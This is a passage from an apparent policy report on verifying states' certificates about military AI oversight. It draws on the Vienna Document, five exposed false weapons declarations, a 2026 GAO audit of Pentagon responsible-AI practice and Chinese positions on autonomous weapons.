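There is no public sign that Russia has since resumed its reports. In April 2026 its chief delegate in Vienna rejected talks among small groups of states on modernising the document and exchanging military information (Zhdanova, 2026, *Summing up the work of the Informal Working Group*). She said Russia still accepted arms control in principle, but would agree to new measures only if the West abandoned its policy of confrontation and the talks also covered NATO's expansion. The 2011 document formally remains in force.

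Russia also objects to verification itself. In August 2022 its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that without trust, verification becomes a source of intelligence. His objection reflects the same trade-off between transparency and security. Russia had also benefited from verification, since its inspectors had been in Bavaria two months before it invaded Ukraine.

### What a refusal reveals

The Vienna Document did not prevent the war. Its members used it much as its designers intended, as the UK government's *Correcting Russia's false claims about the OSCE* also points out. They asked questions, called meetings and offered Russia ways to reassure them. But the document gave them no way to force Russia to answer or to penalise it for refusing. The procedure can clear up misunderstandings, but by February 2022 Russia's neighbours understood what its army was doing.

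Others saw the refusal as evidence. Canada's delegate asked what Russia had to hide if its claims were true. Latvia's delegate argued that unless Belarus gave concrete answers, the others could only conclude that Belarus and Russia were hiding something. If the troops had really been on exercise, Russia would have lost little by giving their numbers and return dates, especially since satellites could already see many of them. Its failure to do so made an innocent explanation less likely.

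Russia's earlier refusals were a good sign that it was hiding something, but a poor guide to whether it would attack. In 2014 it also failed to explain its troops near Ukraine, and it went on to fight there. But in April 2021 it answered a similar request by denying any significant activity, in almost the same words as in 2022, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*. Most of the troops near Ukraine that spring went home, though they left much of their equipment behind.

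The inspections may have been more informative than the replies. In 2021 Russia refused to explain its troops but accepted a Swiss inspection in the border regions of Voronezh and Belgorod. In early 2022 it refused inspections too. This is only one comparison, and the pandemic gave Russia an excuse, but other states could see the change only because the document had given them a right to visit.

Belarus answered some questions, attended the meetings and invited observers, but then let Russia attack from its territory. A government that wants to hide something can cooperate just enough to look better than one that refuses outright. The other members judged Belarus mainly by the specific questions it had not answered.

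A refusal would usually reveal less if it concerned military AI. Russia could have given a troop count without telling its rivals much they did not know, but even an honest state has reason to keep details of its targeting software secret. To make refusals informative, an agreement would have to specify in advance a minimum that every state can safely show. The Vienna Document does this by requiring the host to show its tanks but letting it cover sensitive equipment.

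### A visit to a military AI programme

Visitors to a military AI programme could start at the office that reviews weapons. They could ask how many people work there, who can reject a system, and how staff handled a typical case. They could also choose a few reviews from a numbered list kept by the office, which would have to produce those files within hours, with the technical details blacked out but the dates, signatures and stages of approval visible. A state without a working office could prepare one convincing file before the visit, but it would find it much harder to forge hundreds that matched each other and what the staff said.

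At a test range, visitors could watch operators stop a drone during an attack run, or see whether it turns back at the edge of its assigned area. They could also check training records by choosing operators from a list and asking them to show how they take back control. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019), a Russian proposal for updating the document, recommended a workshop on military technologies and rules for the mobile and GPS equipment that inspectors bring. A visit to check military AI would need much stricter rules, since a visitor's phone could record a drone's radio signals or behaviour.

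These visits would give a rival better evidence that a state follows its procedures than a certificate would. But the rival would still learn less about the software than it learns about a brigade by counting tanks. The tanks are what the state reported, and their number limits what the brigade can do. A review file records only what officials decided about a weapon and does not show whether the weapon can tell a soldier from a farmer.

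Watching the software at work would help only a little. Suppose visitors see a drone obey 20 stop commands out of 20. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out only failure rates above about 14%, so the drone might still ignore one command in ten, which would be dangerous. The result also applies only to conditions like those on the range, and in war an enemy may jam the signal or do something the testers never tried.

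The host could also change the software the day after the visit without changing how the drone looks, whereas hiding 40 tanks takes transport, fuel and a place to put them. An ordinary visit can't show that the tested version of the software is the one in service, though technical methods might one day do so without revealing either version.

Visitors would also struggle to find a weapon that nobody had submitted for review. A brigade left off a state's list still needs barracks, roads and vehicle sheds, which give outsiders some idea of where to look. But a review office's staff might not know an unsubmitted weapon exists.

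## False declarations and how they were exposed

A government has less reason to sign a false certificate if others are likely to find out, and in the earlier example a 25% chance of exposure was enough to deter the government. No state has yet issued a certificate about its military AI, so the best evidence on exposure comes from declarations about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Inspectors and historians have documented five false declarations in detail.

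### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons, took effect in March 1975 with the Soviet Union as a member. It gave no one the right to inspect, so Soviet membership worked much like self-certification. From 1987 the Soviet government filed the annual declarations that members exchange to build confidence, which described its laboratories as doing only permitted work.

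The Soviet government was in fact running an offensive biological weapons programme that involved tens of thousands of people. An officially civilian organisation, Biopreparat, did much of the research and production, and a small directorate of the General Staff ran the military side.

Western governments grew suspicious after anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Much stronger evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected to Britain. A presentation by CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, lists him as the programme's first major defector. Soviet leaders then debated the cover-up privately while rejecting American and British protests, according to internal documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open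 the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts denied everything, but the experts left more suspicious.

The lie had lasted 14 years when Pasechnik defected and 17 when President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement that provided for visits. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russian officials offered an immediate tour of a site in St Petersburg, but the Americans and British said they needed time to prepare. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in the autumn and supplied much more detail. The visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s, and Russia never allowed them at its military biological sites.

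Much about the Soviet programme is still unknown. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a 900-page book whose authors could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against. Insiders who reveal a programme can also be wrong about parts of it. Alibek wrote of preparing agents for SS-18 missiles, but the book concludes that the Soviet Union never completed a system for delivering biological bomblets with them.

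### Iraq's "full, final and complete" disclosures

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN required Iraq to declare and give up its weapons of mass destruction, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check. Iraq denied in April 1991 that it had biological weapons. In May 1992 it submitted what the UN called a "full, final and complete disclosure", in which it admitted only to defensive research.

Iraq had in fact produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, much of it at a supposedly civilian plant called Al Hakam, and had filled bombs and missile warheads with them. Inspectors had visited Al Hakam and missed this. An early report quoted by CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, concluded that the plant could not make biological weapons because it lacked proper containment. It predicted that future discoveries would involve only technical omissions and oversights.

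Trade records changed that view. Late in 1994 UNSCOM discovered that an Iraqi state import division had bought growth media, nutrients used to grow bacteria, according to the Middle East Policy Council. Iraq imported 42 tonnes before 1991, and monitors found 22 tonnes of it unused, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. Iraq had to explain the other 20 tonnes, far more than its hospitals could have needed. In February 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant, and Iraq "continued to deny flatly and categorically any biological weapons activities", according to UN records reproduced by FAS. A second disclosure in March was also false.

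UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq admitted to an offensive programme on 1 July 1995 but still denied having put the agents into weapons. Many accounts credit the exposure to Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, but he left for Jordan on 8 August, five weeks after that admission. After he left, Iraq also admitted to having put the agents into weapons, and UNSCOM obtained a large cache of documents. The trade records had therefore exposed the production, and Kamel's departure led to the disclosure of most of the rest, just over four years after the original denial.

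UNSCOM destroyed Al Hakam in 1996 but never came to trust Iraq's declarations. The Washington Institute judged that a further Iraqi disclosure in September 1997 still withheld and distorted information. In a 1999 report to the UN, UNSCOM wrote that it had no firm basis for a material balance, which compares what a state acquired with what it used, destroyed or still holds. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no biological weapons stocks. Iraq's central claim had become true, but its rivals did not believe it because Iraq had lied for so long.

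### North Korea's plutonium

On 4 May 1992 North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA. It said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

The IAEA concluded that there had been several operations. Its inspectors had wiped the insides of the sealed boxes in which workers handled freshly purified plutonium, and laboratories used the residue to work out when the purification had taken place. Purified plutonium contains almost no americium-241, but one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, the age in years is roughly:

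t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

An R of 0.05 means the plutonium is about one year old, 0.10 about two years and 0.16 about three. After a single operation, all the residue should have been the same age. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), the analyses pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium North Korea presented, so the two could not have come only from the same fuel.

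These inconsistencies began to emerge in July 1992, two months after the declaration. That autumn other governments gave the IAEA intelligence about two hidden waste sites. American satellite photographs taken over several years showed that North Korea had covered one site with earth and landscaping. At the other, it had piled soil around a two-storey building until the lower floor became a basement. IAEA officials had visited this building in September, before they received the photographs, and had seen what looked like a one-storey structure under military control.

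North Korea refused to let inspectors back in, saying the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) rejects this excuse. A military site was not exempt if the agency had reason to think access was relevant to safeguards. Under a scheme that exempted all military sites, North Korea's objection would have been valid.

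The IAEA's board demanded special inspections in February 1993. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. The samples had shown that North Korea's declaration was false, but not by how much. In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so fast that inspectors could no longer select the fuel rods that would have shown how much plutonium it had diverted. Albright thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or two weapons, but warned that such estimates could be high because nobody wanted to guess too low.

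### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Its declaration was partly true. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, verified that all 27 production facilities Syria had declared were destroyed, as were all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014.

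Bashar al-Assad's government had kept other weapons. The OPCW began to find gaps in the declaration in 2014, and Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. Over 11 years, inspectors raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. Just after Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW (2024) acknowledged that some of the 19 open issues involved large amounts of chemical weapons.

The new government gave the inspectors access, documents and interviews with former weapons experts. In May 2026, more than 12 years after the declaration, a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The OPCW has information that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 declared may have been involved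 in chemical weapons work.

In 2021, OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights until it resolved every open issue. They relaxed this condition in November 2025 to allow for progress, and the OPCW's Executive Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026). Syria amended its declaration in June. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. By late November, Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages, according to its emergencies minister, quoted in the Arabic edition of Asharq Al-Awsat, and inspectors had found more equipment that was probably linked to the programme.

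A state may keep an ally's support even after its false declarations are exposed. Despite this evidence, Russia, Assad's former ally, told the UN Security Council in September that it had "reasonable doubts" about findings against his government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

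According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, most analysts assumed that South Korea, an American ally, would follow its nuclear safeguards strictly because it gained so much from a clean reputation. South Korea's reports to the IAEA mentioned no enrichment or plutonium separation, and it told the agency that its research on laser enrichment technology used no nuclear material.

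Scientists at a South Korean state research institute separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982. In 2000 they used lasers to enrich uranium to an average of about 10%, and to as much as 77% in places, though they made only 200 milligrams. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) also lists undeclared production of about 154 kilograms of uranium metal.

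Sampling exposed South Korea's plutonium experiment. In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles that did not fit any declared activity, but it treated the finding with caution because the sampling technique was new. South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment when the agency asked in 1999. A second set of samples confirmed the result in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the work in March 2004, nearly 22 years after the experiment.

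The enrichment came to light about four years later, after South Korea's reporting duties expanded. The country had refused two requests to visit its laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. In February 2004 a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, took effect and required it to declare more and give inspectors wider access. The government said it discovered the experiments in June, and it reported them in August.

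In November 2004 the IAEA's board called the failures a serious concern but noted that the quantities were small and welcomed South Korea's corrective steps. It did not refer the case to the Security Council. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that Iran had done much the same and faced indefinite investigation. The comparison is only partly fair, since Iran was also building a large enrichment plant. Still, if members go easier on friendly states, those states risk less by signing a false certificate.

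### What exposed each declaration

| Case | Insiders | Trade records | Physical samples | Satellites | Access on site | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Pasechnik, then Alibek | No major role | Confirmed the cause at Sverdlovsk after the admission | Added to suspicions about sites | 1991 visits increased suspicion | 14 years to the first major defector |
| Iraq | Kamel's departure brought out the filled weapons | Growth-media imports revealed production | No major role | No major role | Monitors found unused growth media | Just over 4 years |
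| North Korea | No major role | No major role | Revealed several separation operations | Showed disguised waste sites | Allowed sampling; host later refused it | 2 months to the first inconsistencies |
| Syria | Former experts talked after 2024 | No major role | Raised doubts | No major role | Found hidden munitions | Over 12 years to the main find |
| South Korea | No major role | No major role | Revealed plutonium work | No major role | New access rules preceded the enrichment disclosure | Nearly 22 years for plutonium, 4 for enrichment |

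The sources worked best together. The teams that visited North Korea's buried building and Al Hakam were both misled when they relied on access alone. They needed the old photographs to know that the North Korean building had a lower floor, and the import figures to work out what Al Hakam was for.

Many of these openings also followed a political upheaval. Iraq admitted inspectors because it had lost a war, Syria opened its sites after rebels overthrew Assad, and Yeltsin made his admission after the Soviet Union collapsed. A rival cannot count on a similar upheaval in a great power that signs a certificate on military AI.

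### Telling lies from mistakes

A declaration can be false because a government lied, because its officials were careless, or because subordinates hid the facts from them. Inspectors can't observe intent directly, so they look at how a state responds when they point out a discrepancy. Iraq admitted to producing biological agents only when UNSCOM could already prove it, and to filling weapons with them only after Kamel had left and could reveal it himself. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* reports that Iraq protested in July 1995 when inspectors destroyed equipment they suspected it had bought for weapons work, then conceded in November that they had been right. An honest official who had forgotten a shipment would have had less reason to keep defending the earlier account.

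Inspectors also test innocent explanations against the physical evidence. North Korea said that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with newer waste and altered the isotopes, and that the IAEA had misjudged how the reactor irradiated its fuel. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of how the reactor had operated might explain a few inconsistencies. Others remained unexplained, particularly the measurements from inside the sealed boxes. Poor bookkeeping also does not easily explain why North Korea landscaped over a waste site shortly before the inspectors arrived.

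South Korea is the hardest case to classify. Its government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge and only the institute's president had authorised the laser experiments. Once it disclosed them, it let inspectors interview staff, take samples and seal equipment. But the records also contained false entries, including an inventory dated 31 May 1982 that listed a small fuel assembly as still in the reactor after the scientists had dissolved it. The IAEA recorded failures to report but did not rule on who had meant to deceive it. A defence minister who certified that every AI weapon had passed review could be in the same position if a laboratory had hidden one.

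Syria's new government shows how an honest declaration can be incomplete. It inherited a false declaration, sites that Israel had bombed, and unsorted records. Its ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate. At one site, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported them, and the army opened an investigation. Syria told the inspectors about this and gave them documents, as they would expect from a government trying to correct the record. Someone inside that government could still have taken the cylinders.

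### Which sources would work for military AI

Insiders would still be useful, because an official who knew that a weapon had skipped its review could say so and carry the proof out on a memory stick. The risk of exposure depends on how many people know and how likely each is to talk. Suppose 12 people know that a certificate is false. If each has a 1% chance a year of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them has done so passes the 25% threshold in less than two and a half years, compared with 24 years if each has a 0.1% chance.

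The Soviet case suggests that the chance of a worker exposing a secret weapons programme can be extremely low in a closed country. If an average of 20,000 people worked on biological weapons each year, they did 280,000 person-years of work between the Biological Weapons Convention taking effect and the programme's first major defection. Most of them knew only a small part of the programme and could not travel abroad, and people in open countries would probably leak sooner. But in South Korea, a democracy, none of the some 14 scientists who took part in the laser enrichment experiments exposed the work publicly.

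Governments can also plant false insiders. Leitenberg told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that American agencies had used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was continuing a secret biological weapons programme after renouncing such weapons in November 1969. Washington stopped the messages in 1971. The Soviet documents now available do not show whether the messages influenced Soviet policy. A rival that received a leak about AI oversight would have to consider whether another government had written it.

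Procurement records would be most useful for checking hardware. If a state had bought 100,000 AI chips and its declared data centres held 60,000, others could ask about the rest, much as UNSCOM asked about growth media. They could also look for purchases that real oversight requires. A ministry that claims to test every drone should be buying target vehicles, range time and recording equipment. However, a state that makes its own chips leaves no import records, and records of imports can be slow to obtain. In 1999, UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer its questions about what Iraq had bought from abroad. Chip records would also not show whether officials had reviewed the software running on the chips.

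Military AI has no good equivalent to the physical samples used in nuclear inspections. Inspectors can date plutonium because it decays at a fixed rate, but an official can change the date on an AI test report in seconds. Cryptographic and hardware checks might eventually provide comparable evidence. Engineers can study a drone captured in battle, but only after the war has started, and its software may be damaged or encrypted.

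Satellites can find large data centres from their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, so a state would struggle to hide one the way North Korea hid its nuclear waste. But a data centre looks the same whether the military models inside it operate under strict rules or none. Visitors could learn more from the review files, but a certificate scheme without inspection would give them no right to see those files.

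### The lies nobody found

We know about these five false declarations only because someone exposed them, so they can't show how often false declarations are exposed. If Pasechnik had not defected and UNSCOM had not counted the growth media, the Soviet and Iraqi declarations might still pass for true. Inspectors had already cleared Al Hakam once. Other declarations that look honest today may also be false, especially those from states that nobody suspects.

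The known cases also make exposure look faster than it is. Suppose each lie takes 20 years on average to come out, with the same chance of exposure every year. Twenty years after a group of lies began, about 37% would still be secret. A researcher would see only the other 63%, which would have taken about eight years on average to come out.

This makes the long delays in the table more worrying. Exposing Iraq took four years, and an AI weapon may go through several generations of software in that time. Even a state that expected its lie to come out could replace the system, and the officials who signed the certificate, long before anyone proved the certificate false.

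## Whether American oversight is followed

A certificate can also become untrue without anyone lying, because officials leave, offices shrink and presidents replace the rules while the signed statement stays the same. The United States is the best place to study this because its auditors publish much of what they find about the military. On 14 October 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, reported on how the Pentagon applies its own guidance on responsible AI.

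### What ten officials told the auditors

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examines the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI and its 2022 plan for putting them into practice. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI "use cases" as of February 2026. A use case is a specific scenario in which someone uses AI, so this is not a count of weapons. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the officials were still gathering information and thought the number was probably higher. Without a complete list, the Pentagon could not confidently certify anything about all of its AI.

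GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one use case. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the study, lists the ten parts as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two military commands and three defence agencies. The use cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

| Subject | What the ten respondents reported |
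|---|---|
| Project requirements | Four said they were not aligned with the tenets |
| Monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it to be continuous; three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

A tenet missing from a project's requirements may have little effect on the finished system, because engineers build to the requirements and testers check against them. Still, the four projects whose requirements did not match the tenets were not necessarily unsafe or in breach of a rule, since the tenets are only guidance and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The answers about risk are harder to interpret, because oversight is partly meant to find risks. The four offices that had found none may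 have had safer systems or may not have looked hard enough.

The survey shows that a certificate's accuracy depends heavily on what it covers. Certifying that the Pentagon was setting up oversight bodies would have been accurate in nine cases, but certifying that project requirements reflected the tenets would have been false in four.

Ten cases are too few to show how common these problems are. GAO didn't choose them at random, and it warned against generalising from them. Even in a random sample of ten, finding four with misaligned requirements would be consistent with a true share of about 12% to 74%, at the 95% confidence level. The respondents were also describing their own organisations' work, which may have made their answers more favourable.

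Bot Mutiny reports two comments that would worry a rival more than the counts. The Marine Corps said it could not use the responsible-AI tools in its classified environment, where armed forces tend to keep their most sensitive work. The Air Force said some of its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. An Air Force official who certified such a model would rely partly on the company's word.

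### The office behind the guidance

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is supposed to help the rest of the department apply the tenets. A 2023 memo authorised ten positions for this work, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while their parent office was restructuring. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the 2022 plan were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

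The division also runs a working council where parts of the department can compare problems and share tools. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because, officials said, they were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had difficulties during this gap that collaboration might have eased. The Air Force, for instance, struggled to find out what others were doing while it was building its own system of AI governance.

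GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter with defined duties and a meeting schedule, and that it address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative confirmed in the NPR story published by KJZZ that the Pentagon had not carried out either by 22 October, though that was only eight days after the report came out.

An older recommendation better shows how long the Pentagon can take to act on what it agrees to do. GAO had asked it to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, and in August 2024 it sent GAO a plan to classify the relevant jobs by September 2026. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further information. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, GAO now wants Congress to consider ordering the department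 to act on this recommendation and another open one, about who is responsible for which AI work.

Officials have acted faster on other audits. The Pentagon's inspector general made two recommendations in a report on how the same AI office governs and buys AI, and had closed one of them by the time the report came out. The inspector general closes a recommendation only after verifying that officials have made the agreed correction.

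GAO treats responsible AI as a way to adopt AI sooner, because troops more readily use systems they trust. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, however, said in a January 2026 speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A government can hold this view openly and sincerely, but a rival should then expect that government to give oversight less time and fewer staff than a certificate might imply.

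### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon's independent operational test office has also lost staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that a June 2026 GAO review found staffing had partly recovered, to 45 positions, by September 2025. Over the same period the number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173, leaving nearly four programmes for each civilian position, compared with about two before the cuts.

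Some programmes left the list for good reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. The bigger gap is in programmes that use a faster acquisition route. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programmes. Its staff warned that the armed services could use this and other rapid routes to avoid legally required tests. The cuts also closed a team whose work included emerging technologies. Staff had less secure workspace for classified material, and a stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, according to Legis1.

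GAO concluded that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were more likely to reach troops, but it did not confirm a case of this. The figures cover weapons of every kind, so they don't show how many AI weapons lost an independent check. Hegseth has defended the wider push for speed by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point, because soldiers can also die waiting for a weapon, but this trade-off concerns American soldiers. A rival worried about an accidental attack would want the tests.

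### Quicker approvals and a new command

The memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 sets a 10-day target for legal reviews. ExecutiveGov reports that it also bars one armed service from repeating a safety review that another has done for the same system and use, unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must give interim or conditional approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and can finish the longer paperwork later. Any request unanswered after 30 days goes to the secretary's front office.

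Much of this is sensible, since a second review of an identical system may find nothing new. The memo also leaves the rules on using these weapons unchanged and tells the department not to count a delivery as a success until operators can use the system lawfully and safely. But a certificate that every counter-drone weapon had approval before use would now cover weapons with interim approvals or reviews borrowed from another service. If a weapon's software changes often, the reliability of a borrowed review depends on someone's judgment that the latest update was not material.

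The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to NDTV, the revised doctrine suggests that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns commanders not to rely too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Outsiders learned this about two months later because Bloomberg had seen the document.

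The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, another official claimed more broadly that human operators had always been in the loop under Directive 3000.09. The directive's 2023 text contains no such rule, and American warships have long carried guns that can pick out and shoot down incoming missiles without an order for each shot. The officials may have meant offensive weapons, or only newer software. Tan noted during the summer that the Pentagon had never directly denied deploying fully autonomous offensive weapons, though no reports suggested that it was doing so.

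Michael Horowitz, who oversaw work on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update President Trump had ordered. He trusts the military to want reliable weapons. This is again the argument from self-interest, which would apply whether or not the United States signed a certificate.

Responsibility for many of these weapons may also move soon. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent reports that the team building it planned to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December and to send the president a choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. According to the team's memo, the secretary can delegate authorities he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation. If an official certified in 2024 that a particular office controlled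 a drone programme, that office could have lost control of it by 2027.

### What reaches Congress

Some members of Congress should know more than GAO has published, because the law requires the Pentagon to send the defence committees annual reports on autonomous weapons. A foreign government can read those reports only if someone releases or leaks them. It could still try to judge how seriously the Pentagon takes its reporting duties in general.

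The evidence on whether American oversight is followed is mixed. Congress told the operational test office to report, within 60 days of a 2026 spending act, on how the cuts had affected testing, and the office had not done so by May. In comments reported by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said AI could draft in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take staff 200. He was speaking about reports in general, not those on autonomous weapons. The time saved is an obvious attraction, since the number of reports Congress demands from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. But a report is useful as a check partly because an official has had to look at the records and stand behind the result, and five hours may not leave much time for that.

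Legislators want more information. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth what the Pentagon was considering for the new version of the directive and had not received a reply about a week later. Three other Democratic senators wrote on 21 September that they were increasingly concerned about agencies putting the speed of AI adoption ahead of governance. The Senate's draft defence act would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons.

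### A certificate from November 2024

The United States never sent anyone a certificate of this kind. But suppose an American official had signed these five lines in November 2024 and a rival had reread them in December 2026.

| Line of the certificate | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. The Pentagon has ethical principles and six tenets for responsible AI. | Still held |
| 2. A presidential framework bans certain uses of AI and requires agencies to list their high-impact uses every year. | Lapsed on 5 June 2026 |
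| 3. The Pentagon's chief AI officer reports directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. | Lapsed in August 2025 |
| 4. An independent office oversees operational testing of weapons. | Still held |
| 5. Every autonomous weapon that needed senior review has passed it or received a waiver. | Outsiders cannot know |

The Pentagon's responsible AI tenets and its test office both remain, but this is less reassuring than it looks. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy added that responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which is probably not how a reader in 2024 would have understood the term. The test office has kept about a third of its civilian positions.

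Line 2 lapsed because a new president rescinded the framework. Line 3 lapsed when the Pentagon placed its chief AI officer under the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also responsible for developing new technology. Both changes were lawful and public. Outsiders could not have checked line 5 even on the day of signing, because the Pentagon does not discuss its reviews of particular weapons.

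Choosing different lines would have changed the score, but the pattern is probably general. Lines 1 and 4 lasted partly because they contain so little detail. A precise claim is more useful to a rival because evidence can disprove it, but that also means it goes out of date sooner.

A sixth line could state that a working council on responsible AI meets regularly. The council stopped meeting in "late 2024", so this line may have been false when the official signed it, and the official might well not have known. If the last meeting was just before the signing, the official could have signed the same line truthfully in both November 2024 and November 2025, and neither certificate would have shown the months without a meeting.

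### Two ways to read the audits

Supporters of certification can cite the audits as evidence in their favor. Pentagon officials told GAO about empty posts and missed meetings, and GAO published the details, which analysts in Beijing or Moscow can read for free. An American official who falsely certified that the responsible-AI office was fully staffed would have risked being publicly contradicted. A certificate from a country with auditors like these therefore deserves more trust than the same certificate from a country without them, at least on subjects the auditors examine.

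Sceptics can point out that the disclosures were late and incomplete. GAO published its survey 14 months after the last answers came in, and the public read about the council's lapse nearly two years after the meetings stopped. The study covers how the Pentagon manages AI, and outsiders can't tell from it whether a particular weapon passed senior review. Auditors also depend on access and on Congress asking the right questions.

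Both readings are right about the evidence, and they are compatible if a certificate is treated as describing oversight on a given date and needing updates when that oversight changes. Congress already requires the Pentagon to report any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. A certificate scheme could require the same for every line a state had certified. Without that requirement, a rival that compared the 2024 certificate with the 2026 audits might conclude that the United States had lied about its oversight, when officials had only let parts of it lapse.

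## What China discloses about its military AI governance

China publishes principles for military AI but very little about the rules its own forces follow. If China and the United States exchanged certificates, China could compare the American one with a public directive, audit reports and the American press. The United States would have to rely mostly on its intelligence services to check the Chinese one. Chinese officials have long argued, mainly about nuclear weapons, that countries don't have to be equally open.

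### Official papers from 2018 to 2025

In April 2018 China told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its working paper said such weapons have five features: they are lethal, act without human intervention for the whole mission, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expected. A drone that picks its own targets but has a working off switch lacks the third feature, so the ban would not cover it. China could probably have accepted this ban without giving up any weapon an army would want.

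A second paper, from 2022, called weapons with these features unacceptable but accepted others, even highly autonomous ones, provided that people could suspend them at any time. This standard is strict, and the large uncrewed submarines that China paraded in Beijing in September 2025 might not meet it. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so a submarine running deep may not receive an order to stop. If China certified that people can suspend all its autonomous weapons at any time, a rival could ask whether these submarines carry weapons and how an operator would reach them.

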